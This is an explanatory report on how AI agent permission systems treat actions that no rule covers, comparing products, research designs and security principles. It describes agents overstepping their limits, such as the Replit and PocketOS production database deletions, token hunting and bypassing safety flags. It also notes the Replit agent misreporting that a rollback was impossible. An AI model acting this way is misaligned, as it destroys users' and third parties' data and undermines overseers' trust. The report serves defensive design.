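# Default risk levels for unclassified actions in AI agent permission systems

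## What is an unclassified action in an agent permission system?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a shell, a web browser or a database connection. A permission system is software that checks each action the agent proposes, then runs it, blocks it or holds it until a person answers. Most permission systems sort actions into lists or categories, such as actions the agent may take freely and actions it may never take. An unclassified action is one that falls outside all of them. The system must still run, block or hold it, and the system's default determines which.

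An unclassified action in an agent permission system is one to which nobody has assigned a risk level, and it may be harmless or disastrous. The term is confusing because "unclassified" means "not secret" in government. "Unmapped action" avoids this confusion.

### Tool calls, rules and tiers

A model cannot open a file or send a message by itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual sequence: the model receives definitions of the available tools and produces a structured call, the host software executes the call, and the result goes back to the model, where it can influence the next step. A tool call consists of a named tool and its arguments, such as an email tool with a recipient and a text, or a shell with the command `git status`. The permission check happens after the model proposes a call and before the software executes it. Anthropic,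 which makes the coding agent Claude Code, stresses in its documentation that the software, not the model, enforces the rules. Instructions in a prompt can change what the agent tries to do, but not what the software allows.

A permission rule pairs a description of some calls with a response to them. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets matching calls run without approval, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a deny rule blocks them. The description is often a text pattern. For example, `Bash(git log *)` covers every shell command that begins with `git log`. If several rules match a call, deny takes precedence over ask, and ask over allow, even when the overridden rule is more specific. Rules in other systems describe a call's effects instead of its text. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) lists 28 rule templates with recommended responses, such as blocking permanent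 deletion, asking before sending data to an external host, and allowing read-only inspection. A model then estimates whether a call fits the template.

Risk tiers are coarser than rules. A tier is a level, such as low or high, that determines how the system handles everything placed in it. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) uses four tiers for an agent that works with calendars, email, files and search.

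| Tier | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Reading, with no change to anything outside | Search a calendar |
| R1 | Reversible changes of low impact | Draft an email without sending it |
| R2 | Changes that outsiders can see, or that touch money or privacy | Send an email to an external recipient |
| R3 | Destructive changes, or changes that are hard to reverse | Delete a file permanently |

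Younesi assigns the tier to the whole call, including its arguments, based on how reversible the action is and how far its effects reach. The same tool can be R0 when its arguments specify a narrow read and R2 or R3 when they widen the scope. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) instead assigns each tool one of five levels based only on its name and description. A tool for deleting calendar events therefore has the same level whether a call deletes one event or a whole recurring series.

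Younesi calls the R0 to R3 scheme a research annotation, not a security standard. One weakness is that its wording makes reading a private key R0, because reading changes nothing, while *Risk-Aware Reranking* puts access to sensitive data at the third of its five levels. Such an action may be in the wrong category, but it still has one, unlike an unmapped action.

### How an action ends up unmapped

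Even carefully written rules leave gaps. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, point out that a user cannot specify every permission before a task begins, because new sub-goals appear and the outside world changes as the agent works. It helps to distinguish three kinds of gap.

**No rule matches the call.** Sometimes the rule-writer wrote no rule covering the action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a professional software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. One group set standing rules for four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five of the 18 actions fell under none of the four, though Yan did not intend the categories to be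 exhaustive. In other cases a suitable rule exists, but its wording does not match the call. Anthropic warns that a rule against `git push`, the command that uploads code to a shared repository, does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. A rule meant to permit downloads from GitHub can also miss one because the address begins with "https" and the rule's pattern begins with "http".

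Unclassified actions are a mix of harmless calls missing from the allow list and dangerous calls missing from the deny list. The proportions depend on which list the author wrote more thoroughly.

**The tool arrives without a description of its effects.** Many agents get tools from outside developers through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The standard has four optional hints that let a developer state whether a tool only reads, whether it destroys anything, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside its own environment. Developers often leave them out. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally installed tool servers at random, got 195 of them to start, and found no hints on 58.8% of their 2,766 tools. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, counted 98,291 tools on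 remotely hosted servers and found no hints on 26.0%. One publisher supplied 45% of those tools and set all four hints on every one; without that publisher, the share with no hints rises to 47.2%. When a tool has no hints, a permission system that sorts actions by effect can't use these developer labels to classify it.

Even when a server provides a hint, the hint may be false, since a server can label a tool read-only and delete files with it. According to a post on the standard's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), makers of agent software should distrust hints from servers they have no reason to trust. The post also explains that when hints are missing, the tool is assumed to make changes, possibly destructive ones, and to reach outside systems. In principle, this leaves no tool unclassified, because every undescribed tool goes in the most dangerous group. This is a cautious default,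 and agent products differ in how strictly they follow it.

**A combination of actions can be unclassified even when each action in it is classified.** Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent that books a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both bookings are permitted and both succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight. The same problem arises in security, where a tool that searches email can't be classified as safe or dangerous without knowing whether the same session also has a tool that can send data out.

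Some combinations of actions have their own rules. Claude Code counts both changing directory and looking at a repository with git as harmless reading, but it asks before doing one after the other because git can execute scripts stored in the new directory. A default doesn't help when a combination has no rule but each call in it does, since defaults apply only to calls that match no rule. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, treat this as a general limit on checking calls one at a time, because a series of individually permitted actions can violate the policy for the task as a whole. The choice of default therefore mainly affects calls without a rule and tools without a description.

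### Allow, ask, refuse

Under default-allow, unmapped actions run without review. Under default-deny they do not run unless someone permits them, and that covers two quite different arrangements.

Some systems block an unclassified action without consulting anyone. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing AI systems in companies, returns "Deny" if no policy statement matches a request. Other systems hold the action until a person approves it. Yan's software prototype does this when it finds no rule, but in the user study from the same research, the five actions that no rule covered ran without approval. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, lets the person who configures it choose whether a denied agent requests the missing permission or skips the action. Anthropic's developer toolkit has a similar setting. It passes a call that nothing else has resolved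 to the developer's own function for a decision, but in `dontAsk` mode it denies the call.

Refusing an unclassified action prevents whatever work it would have done. Asking for approval takes a person's time on every unclassified action, including harmless ones, and the protection is only as good as that person's answers. When an agent works overnight with nobody to ask, the action is blocked just as if it had been refused, but the task also stalls.

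An older access-control specification from OASIS, a standards body, defines four possible responses to a request: Permit, Deny, Indeterminate and NotApplicable. It therefore distinguishes having no applicable policy from denying the request, and whoever builds the system must decide how to handle that case.

### Five calls under three defaults

*Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, contains a short rule set for a coding agent. This example uses five of its rules. The agent may read files and run `git status`. It must ask before running any command that begins with `git push`. It may not read the folder that holds the user's private login keys or run commands with administrator rights (`sudo`). Suppose the user tells this agent to fix a failing test in a project shared with colleagues, and the agent proposes the following calls.

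| Proposed call | Matching rule | Default-allow | Ask | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read `src/parser.js` | Allow | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Read `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, a private key | Deny | Does not run | Does not run | Does not run |
| `git push origin fix-parser` | Ask | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| `npm test` | None | Runs | Waits | Does not run |
| `git -C . push --force origin main` | None | Runs | Waits | Does not run |

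The default makes no difference to the top three rows. The private key matches both the general permission to read and the ban on the key folder, and the ban wins. The default matters only for `npm test`, which runs the project's tests, and the forced push, which replaces the history of the shared branch and can wipe out colleagues' work. The rule on `git push` would have matched the forced push if the agent had written the command in the usual form.

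If the system allows unclassified actions by default, the agent runs the tests and learns whether its fix works, but the colleagues' work may be lost. Refusing those actions protects the shared branch but prevents the agent from testing anything, so the agent must offer an untested fix or give up.

If the default is to ask, the result depends on the user, who gets two prompts in addition to the one for the ordinary push. If the user reads both, approves the tests and rejects the forced push, the outcome is the best of the three defaults, though it takes two interruptions. If the user approves both out of habit, the result is the same as default-allow, but delayed. If the user is away, the result is the same as refusing.

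Whether an action is unmapped depends at least as much on the rules as on the action. Asking the user can change the rules. Claude Code's prompt for `npm test` includes an option not to ask again, which saves a new allow rule, so the same command is mapped the next time. Writing the rules differently can also leave fewer actions unmapped. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* has a template for forced pushes, with "block" as the recommended response. Because the template describes the command's effect rather than its spelling, it would also cover `git -C . push --force`, provided the model recognised the command as a forced push.

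### The two errors

A default can fail by allowing a harmful action or stopping a harmless one. Two rates measure how well a reviewer or an automatic classifier avoids these errors. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions it stops, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it restricts.

Yan built a classifier that sorts tools by their consequences and simulated a strict ban on each category of action in turn. The classifier let through 14% of the tools that the ban should have stopped and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending low-confidence cases to a person reduced the share of banned tools that passed without review to 11%, but raised the share of needless interruptions to 7%. Most of the misses remained because the classifier had classified them with high confidence.

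Blocking harmless actions is the less noticeable error, and explicit rules can cause it as easily as a default can. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) reports seven weeks of research work with a coding agent that had to stay away from certain files. The software refused 64 commands. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands on one line, and the software rejected the whole line because one command triggered a rule. None of those refusals blocked ordinary work on the protected files, so the disruption was small. It could be much greater for an agent with more rules or a stricter default.

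Government secrecy is a useful comparison because officials also label items under uncertainty, and can err by releasing something damaging or withholding something harmless. Decades of these decisions have left a record of the downsides of caution.

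## What do current agent systems do with an action that no rule covers?

Current agent systems have no common default. An action that no rule covers may run, wait for a person's approval, go to a second AI model for review, or fail. Claude Code offers all four as settings, so what happens depends on the setting as much as on the product.

Makers also ship their own lists of commands. Claude Code has a built-in set of read-only shell commands, and Docker's agent software has a list of safe ones, including `ls` and `git status`. In most settings, these run even if the user has written no rules. In practice, an unmapped action is one that neither the user nor the maker listed.

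### Claude Code

In Claude Code, the permission mode determines what happens to a tool call that no rule covers. The UT Austin slides describe the setting that selects the mode as "what happens with no matching rule". Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes.

| Mode | What happens to an unmapped action |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reads run; almost everything else waits for the user |
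| `acceptEdits` | Reads, file edits and common file commands run inside the working folder; other commands wait |
| `plan` | Reads run; edits stay blocked until the user approves a plan |
| `auto` | Reads and edits in the working folder run; a second model judges the rest |
| `dontAsk` | Read-only shell commands run; everything else fails |
| `bypassPermissions` | Runs, with a few exceptions |

The user's rules apply on top of the mode, but the mode changes which rules matter. In `bypassPermissions`, calls run by default, so allow rules have no effect and the user needs a thorough deny list. Ask rules still apply, as do a few built-in checks, such as a prompt before a command that would delete the user's home folder. In `dontAsk`, any call that would have brought up a prompt fails, even one that matches an ask rule, so the user needs a thorough allow list.

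The `acceptEdits` mode allows a whole category of action, including deleting files in the working folder with `rm`. Anthropic recommends the mode to people who prefer to review changes afterwards, for example with `git diff`. That works for files that git tracks, but `git diff` won't show the deletion of a file that git never recorded.

Two people with identical rules can have the same command handled differently. A terminal session normally starts in auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It starts in Manual mode on an Enterprise plan, with an API key, or through another company's cloud. If neither person has a rule for `npm test`, Manual mode asks the user to approve the command, while auto mode has a second model decide whether to allow it.

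When nobody is there to answer prompts, Anthropic suggests two arrangements. One is `dontAsk` with a short allow list, such as permission to read files and run `npm test`, which refuses nearly everything else. The other is `bypassPermissions`, which allows nearly everything, inside a container or virtual machine that limits what the agent can damage. Under `bypassPermissions`, the few calls that would still have prompted the user fail instead. Auto mode can also run unattended. If the second model blocks an action, the agent carries on with its task without it.

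### OpenAI Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more on limiting what any command can reach than on recognising commands. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a local session runs in a sandbox that the operating system enforces. The agent can typically touch only the current project folder, and its network access is off by default. A separate approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask.

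In `workspace-write`, the usual local mode, Codex can read files, edit the project and run routine local commands. OpenAI says that under the `on-request` policy, the agent asks for approval only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox. A command that no rule covers can therefore run without approval if it stays inside the sandbox.

This lets Codex treat the two unmapped calls from the earlier example differently without a rule for either. If the project's tests work offline, running them with `npm test` needs only the project folder, so Codex goes ahead without asking. The forced push to a shared repository needs the network, so Codex has to ask, however the agent writes the command. Claude Code in Manual mode would ask about both.

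The sandbox gives less protection to the files inside it. An unlisted command can overwrite a day of uncommitted work in the project folder without triggering a request to leave the sandbox, because the folder is already inside it.

Two other approval policies change the default. Under `untrusted`, Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set, which is close to an ordinary ask default. Under `never`, it doesn't ask. If the sandbox is still on, a command that needs the network can't reach it, which amounts to a refusal. If the user also selects `danger-full-access`, Codex runs unmapped actions without a sandbox.

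An unattended session can therefore use `never` and rely on the sandbox. OpenAI says its cloud version runs in isolated containers and can't reach the user's own machine. A third option, off by default, keeps the approval requests but sends eligible ones to a reviewer agent instead of the user.

### Docker Agent

Docker's program for running agents labels every call before handling it. According to Docker's *Permissions*, a call is "safe" if it is a listed harmless command or uses a tool whose developer marked it read-only. It is "destructive" if it is a command such as `rm -rf` or uses a tool marked destructive. Everything else is "unknown". If no rule settles the call, the outcome depends on its label and the session's safety mode.

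| Safety mode | Safe | Destructive | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| `strict` | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| `balanced` | Run | Ask | Ask |
| `restricted` | Run | Refuse | Refuse |
| `autonomous` | Run | Run | Run |

Docker labels unknown calls separately but handles them the same way as destructive calls in all four modes. If the user never chooses a mode, the default is close to `balanced`, and Docker runs read-only tools but asks for approval before running anything else.

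The `restricted` mode is for unattended runs, and its fallback never prompts. Custom rules still take precedence, so an allow rule can let an unknown call through, and an "always ask" rule set during the session can produce a prompt. Docker warns that the mode does not replace a sandbox, because the software on the user's own machine enforces the mode.

The order in which a system checks its rules affects how many actions reach the default. Docker checks allow rules before ask rules, while Claude Code checks ask rules first. Suppose a user allows all git commands but wants a prompt before `git push`. Claude Code shows the prompt, but in Docker the broad allow rule matches first and the push runs. A user who moves a rule set from Claude Code to Docker could therefore lose a safeguard without seeing an error.

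The default can also come from a third party. The publisher of an agent for Docker's software can declare `autonomous` in the agent's configuration file, and every call then runs without a prompt unless the user's own settings specify another mode. Docker advises people to read third-party configurations first or to set a mode of their own. Claude Code is stricter in the terminal. It ignores a project's settings file if the file would start a session in `auto` or `bypassPermissions`, but a project can still select `acceptEdits`.

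### Tools without annotations

Docker's labels and some of Codex's approval prompts depend partly on what a tool's developer has declared. According to OpenAI, a call to an MCP tool may need approval because of the tool's annotations, which in the MCP standard are four optional hints and a display title. If the developer omits a hint, its default value applies.

| Hint | What it tells the agent software | Value if missing | What a cautious client does with that value |
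|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | No | Asks for confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes can destroy something, as opposed to only adding | Yes | Warns the user first |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating the same call is safe | No | Doesn't retry automatically after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside systems | Yes | Checks the output for untrusted content |

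Unlike the others, the last hint also matters after the call. A web page or email that a tool returns may contain an attacker's instructions, which a model can mistake for the user's.

All four defaults are the worst case, so a hint that departs from them can only make the software less careful, which is why it matters so much whether the hint can be trusted. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how software could use a hint it can't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that it should ignore hints from untrusted servers altogether. This is simple to do, because the software just treats the tool as if it had no hints. The compromise in the specification is that software treats hints as untrusted by default and each client decides how much weight to give them.

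A marker that makes the software more careful doesn't raise the same problem. In Claude Code, for example, a tool's developer can mark the tool as requiring the user's approval, and even an allow rule doesn't override this. At worst, a dishonest server could use the marker to cause unnecessary prompts.

In practice the cautious defaults protect less than the specification suggests. Many servers ship without annotations, and Model Context Protocol acknowledges that clients "vary in how strictly they honor the pessimistic defaults". Most clients trust any server the user has installed and make no finer distinction. Afsar and Trofimov and Novikov counted many tools without hints. A client that applied the defaults strictly would treat all of these tools as potentially destructive, including those that only look something up, while a client that ignored the defaults would run some that delete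 things.

Developers disagree about whether better annotations are worth having. Those who build autonomous agents tend to think confirmations slow work down and rely on sandboxes, while companies that deploy agents want more annotations than the four existing ones.

### Open and closed defaults across 21 products

Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 production systems as of April 2026, using public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports. Of these, 16 let people configure the agent's scope (the files, tools and networks it can reach), 15 ask for approval while the agent runs, and 14 let people write policies. These counts don't show how each system treats an action that no rule covers. A product with runtime approval might require it for every command or only for a few dangerous patterns.

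Wang and colleagues sort systems into four groups by their default. Open systems allow everything until the user restricts them, while closed systems allow nothing until someone configures them. Partial systems allow common actions and block dangerous ones. Tiered systems use different defaults at different layers. OpenClaw, for example, denies by default at the agent level but allows tools inside its sandbox.

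Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, is in the closed group. Its policy rules are in a configuration file and can distinguish between parameter values within a single tool. No system in the survey has finer-grained rules. It starts in a restricted mode that prompts the user before acting, and the user can grant wider permissions through a dialog. The survey's "closed" group therefore includes systems that ask the user as well as systems that refuse.

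The survey's example of an open default is Aider, a terminal-based coding assistant, because it has no sandbox. The lack of a sandbox affects what an action can reach once it runs, but not whether the user is prompted first. Copilot CLI and Cursor also have open modes, called YOLO and Auto-Run, which skip approval entirely.

Codex's `workspace-write` mode is closed at the edge of the project folder and open inside it, so it fits two different descriptions. Wang and colleagues call it closed and, in their main discussion, "safe but obstructive". OpenAI calls it the low-friction default for local work.

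Wang and colleagues present the choice as a dilemma in which open defaults cause no friction but lead to incidents, while closed defaults are safe but get in the way. They attribute every public incident in their collection to open defaults, including one in which Replit's agent deleted a production database in July 2025. This suggests that open defaults are riskier, but a list of incidents can't show by how much without an estimate of how many people use each kind. They also trace the Replit deletion to a sandbox configuration that granted too much access. That seems more like a mistaken permission than a missing one, and a cautious default for unmapped actions would not have prevented it.

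Part of the survey is out of date. It found no production system that automatically checks an agent's actions against what the user wanted, and it lists asking the user as Claude Code's default. Claude Code now starts in auto mode on three plans, and in that mode a second model blocks actions that go beyond the user's request.

### Research designs

Researchers who design permission systems from scratch have to decide explicitly what happens when no rule covers an action. Their choices vary as much as those of the products, and a design's label doesn't always describe its behavior accurately.

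*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a program that checks each action before it runs and returns one of four verdicts. ALLOW and WARN let the action proceed, BLOCK stops it, and REVIEW passes it to a person or a second policy. The program sorts actions into eleven types, such as reading a file, querying a database or using a credential, and the eleventh is UNKNOWN.

AgentTrust has no separate verdict for UNKNOWN actions. It checks each action against 170 rules and 42 text patterns that indicate risk, and if none matches, it allows the action, whatever its type. Yang calls this intentional and tests it with harmless commands such as `ls -la` and `git status`. Users who want stricter handling can change the fallback to REVIEW.

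AgentTrust can also send difficult cases to a language model, but its standard procedure does this only after the rules have returned WARN or REVIEW. An action that matches no rule gets ALLOW, with a confidence score of 0.6, and never reaches the model. AgentTrust is much more cautious when its own checks fail. If the checking code crashes or the language model is unreachable, it returns REVIEW with a confidence score of 0.3.

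That inference is reliable only if the rules cover the dangerous actions. In one of Yang's test cases, an agent installs a Python package with a misspelled name, a well-known way to get malicious software. The correct verdict was BLOCK, but no rule matched, so AgentTrust allowed the installation and rated its risk "none".

Yang's results show how much a system that allows actions by default depends on its deny list. In a test of 300 scenarios, a simple list of 50 forbidden patterns blocked no harmless actions but missed 88.4% of the actions that should have been blocked. AgentTrust's longer rule set missed 5.4% and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless actions. The second result probably overstates the system's accuracy, because Yang used the same scenarios to develop the rules. A further set of 630 scenarios has a similar weakness. When one of them exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule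 and kept the scenario in the test. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but it leaves fewer actions in the test that no rule covers.

A more cautious design sends any action that no rule covers to a person for approval. Huang and Zhou (2026) call this an "Approval Gate" in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*. The system first applies deny rules, which block dangerous actions unconditionally, and then allow rules, which approve low-risk actions. The allow rules limit the number of prompts, because people who see too many start approving by reflex. Huang and Zhou suggest sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, but warn that very fine categories become a burden to maintain. Manual mode in Claude Code works in much the same way, with ask rules added.

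Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) write in *Agentao* that unknown tools and unclear cases of authority "fail closed", meaning that the system doesn't run them. Their algorithm doesn't quite match this description. It first blocks actions that are unsafe under any policy, then checks the deny rules for the current run, the host's rules and the rules of the current mode. When nothing matches, the system asks for confirmation if the tool carries a flag that requires it, and otherwise runs the action.

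The two can be partly reconciled. A call to a tool that the system has never registered may count as invalid and produce an error, so the system would fail closed. If the tool is registered but no rule mentions it, the outcome depends on the flag. As with MCP annotations, how safe the default is then depends on how carefully someone described the tool. But Jin and colleagues' algorithm treats a missing flag as permission, whereas a missing MCP hint counts as a warning.

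### Defaults compared

| System | Setting | Response to an unmapped action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Manual | Reads run; the rest asks |
| Claude Code | `auto` | Reads and project edits run; a second model judges the rest |
| Claude Code | `dontAsk`, for unattended runs | Refuses all but read-only shell commands |
| Codex | `workspace-write` with `on-request` | Runs inside the sandbox; asks before leaving it |
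| Codex | `workspace-write` with `never` | Runs inside the sandbox; cannot leave it |
| Docker Agent | No mode chosen | Read-only tools run; the rest asks |
| Docker Agent | `restricted`, for unattended runs | Safe calls run; refuses the rest |
| Gemini CLI | Restricted, the starting mode | Asks |
| Aider | Starting setup | Open: no sandbox limits its reach |
| AgentTrust | Standard | Runs if no risk pattern matches |
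| Approval Gate | Standard | Asks |
| Agentao | Modes that permit changes | Runs unless the tool's flag requires confirmation |

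## What is the argument for refusing unlisted actions, and what happens when they are allowed?

One argument for refusing unlisted actions comes from computer security. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system grants access only where a rule permits it and refuses everything else. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the principle in 1975 in a survey of ways to protect information on shared computers. They credited it to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier.

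Saltzer and Schroeder assumed that people who write rules for a large system will give some files and programs too little thought, leaving the default to decide who can use them. They argued that wrongly refusing access is safer than wrongly granting it, because someone who needs the access will soon notice the refusal. People may never notice wrongly granted access in ordinary use, since most don't test what they shouldn't be able to open. The argument for refusing by default therefore depends on wrong refusals being detected quickly.

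The same reasoning applies to errors in the rules. Suppose a developer misspells a rule that permits `npm test`. The tests don't run, and the developer finds the typo the same day. If the misspelled rule was meant to forbid forced pushes, nothing looks wrong until a forced push goes through.

Saltzer and Schroeder also thought the default affects how designers think. Under fail-safe defaults, a designer has to justify each grant of access, which they considered sounder than justifying each refusal. But they offered their eight design principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and a default that refuses too much can violate another of the eight, that protection must be easy enough for people to use correctly.

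### Deny by default in security standards

NIST, the US standards agency, includes the principle in SP 800-53, its main catalogue of security controls. One control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Deny By Default — Allow By Exception*, requires organisations to deny network traffic by default and allow it by exception, in both directions. According to CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception*, the purpose is to allow only essential and approved connections. A second control, which appears in STIGViewer's *Authorized Software — Allow-by-exception*, requires organisations to list the programs that may run, block all others, and keep reviewing the list.

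NIST assigns both controls only to systems of moderate and high impact. Other standards are more flexible. The University of Toronto, for example, lets its units choose between a list of forbidden software and a list of permitted software. It recommends one of these lists for less sensitive data and requires one for the two most sensitive levels.

These controls apply to programs and connections, which are much coarser than an agent's actions. An organisation that puts `git` on its list of permitted programs meets the software control, but also permits every git command, including a forced push.

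*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is the main official guidance on agents. Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it, and CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May 2026. It tells organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also asks for least privilege, where an agent gets only the access its task requires.

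The agencies come closest to addressing defaults when they warn that an incomplete or outdated allow list can give an agent more access than intended. An incomplete list would have this effect only if the system runs unlisted calls, since a missing entry should otherwise lead to a refusal. An outdated list can have it even if the system refuses unlisted calls, because an old entry may still permit something that has since become dangerous.

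*Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, applies the principle to agents that run unattended. If a required approval is missing, the system should stop and report what it was about to do. The slides warn developers never to treat an operator's absence as permission.

### The Replit deletion

The best-known case of an agent doing damage that no software rule prevented happened in July 2025. Replit lets people build apps by describing them to an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, had spent nine days and more than 100 hours building an app with it. According to SaaStr, the agent then deleted the production database, which held live records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

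Lemkin had declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the project also contained a file with instructions for the agent to make no changes without permission and to show every proposed change first. The agent ran `npm run db:push`, which altered the live database, and later wrote that it had "panicked" because the database looked empty.

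A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence. This agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, a claim that was easier to check than its motives. The rollback worked, and The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described the feature.

Lemkin had therefore ruled the action out, but only in text that the model read. No rule in the software enforced the freeze, and SaaStr says that Replit's design made a real freeze impossible. Development and live use also shared one database, which the agent could write to. Wang and colleagues blame the deletion on this excessive access.

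A default that applied to each command could still have interrupted the agent. If Replit had asked before running any unlisted command, Lemkin would have seen a proposed database change during a freeze and would probably have rejected it. Refusing unlisted commands would have blocked the change without needing his decision. But either default would have helped only if `npm run db:push` was unlisted. People building an app change its database often, so after nine days Lemkin might well have put the command on an allow list to avoid the prompts.

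Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable (Fortune, 2025), and the company changed what the agent could access. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent works on a separate development database and, for most apps, can view live data only through a read-only copy. The same command would now change the development database without affecting customers' records.

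### The PocketOS deletion

A similar deletion followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes an agent in the code editor Cursor doing a routine task in a test environment. The agent ran into a credential error and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and deleted the production database in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data.

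Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Railway's interface carried out the deletion request without asking for confirmation. The agent later faulted itself by quoting a rule from its instructions that banned destructive git commands. Deleting a storage volume over the web is not a git command, so the rule, read literally, did not cover the most destructive thing the agent did.

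In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account, which matches Crane's on the main events but not on the tokens. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit them, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the setup process didn't make it obvious which one to choose. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the disruption lasted 30 hours and that PocketOS has its data back.

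Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask for approval. If it had asked, the prompt would have included `volumeDelete` during a task that called for no deletion. An attentive user would have stopped the request, even though the volume's identifier gave no sign that the volume held live data. Refusing unlisted actions would also have prevented the deletion, unless the user had already allowed `curl`, the general-purpose program that sent the request.

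A cautious default on Railway's side would have been more dependable. If the token had permitted only changes to domains, the deletion would have failed regardless of how the agent phrased the command or what the user had approved.

### Anthropic's incident log

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples, taken from an internal log, of agents going beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic doesn't say which permission settings applied in each case, so the table shows what would have happened under each default if no rule had covered the action.

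| What the agent did or tried to do | Refuse | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted branches on the shared server after a request to "clean up old branches" | Stops it | Works if the user notices that the branches aren't local |
| Uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster | Stops it | Works if the user spots the token |
| Tried to change the structure of a production database | Stops it | Works if the user checks which database it is |
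| Chose a job on the cluster by its similar name and tried to cancel it | Stops it, but also stops the cancellation the user asked for | Works if the user recognises the wrong job |
| Prepared to post a script to an outside website | Stops it | Likely to work, since the command names the site |
| Searched settings and files for other access tokens | Stops it only if searching is unlisted | Same condition |
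| Retried a failed deployment with a flag that skips the safety check | Stops it only if the deployment rule excludes the flag | Same condition |

The "if no rule covered it" assumption is doubtful in the last two rows. Claude Code runs file reads and searches without approval, so a search for tokens may never reach the default. The deployment had already run once without the flag, so some rule or person must have permitted it. If it was a rule that allows the deployment command with any arguments, it also allows the retry with the flag.

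Refusing looks better than asking in the other five rows, because it doesn't depend on what the user notices. But the log contains only actions that went wrong, so it can't be used to count the useful commands that refusing by default would have blocked in the same sessions.

### Harm to someone other than the user

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice in August about an AI assistant that a gym customer used to book classes. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval, and it could not undo the removal.

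Either default might have prevented the removal if the permission system had treated it as a separate action from booking. If the user had allowed the assistant to use the gym's website as a whole, that permission probably covered both actions. The directorate recommends that a person approve an agent's actions, particularly those that affect outside services or other users. Someone in the other customer's position has no say in how the agent is configured and would never see an approval prompt.

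### How well the premises fit agents

The argument for refusing unlisted actions assumes that some cases will always be overlooked, and this premise is stronger for agents than it was for shared computers in 1975. Saltzer and Schroeder were considering files and programs that somebody could, in principle, list. An agent can write and run a new program, so nobody can list all its possible actions. Wang and colleagues add that the same instruction can be safe or unsafe depending on the project. Whether an agent can safely delete all temporary files, for example, depends on what the user keeps in them. The six agencies also warn that agents can combine tools in unexpected sequences.

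Agents can take an open-ended range of actions, so allow lists are incomplete too, and default-deny wrongly refuses more actions than it would with a fixed set of files. Users respond by writing broader rules. Many Claude Code users allow every command that starts with `python`, or even every shell command, for convenience. Such rules leave hardly any actions unlisted, so a system that denies by default behaves much like one that allows by default. Claude Code suspends these rules when the user enters auto mode, but Anthropic admits that its list of rules to suspend is also incomplete.

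**The claim that people notice wrong refusals and miss wrong permissions is only partly true for agents.** A user watching the session will see a needless prompt or a failed command. In auto mode, though, Claude Code passes the refusal back to the agent with a reason and tells it to look for a safer way, which Anthropic says it usually finds. This keeps a mistaken refusal from ending a long task, but the user may never hear of the mistake or correct the rule behind it. Secrecy systems have a similar problem, since people rarely ask for a document they don't know exists.

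The premise that wrong permissions go unnoticed fits leaks better than deletions. Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, because a missing database is hard to overlook. A token copied to a shared cluster breaks nothing, so weeks could pass before anyone finds it. Even with a deletion, quick detection helps only if someone can restore the data.

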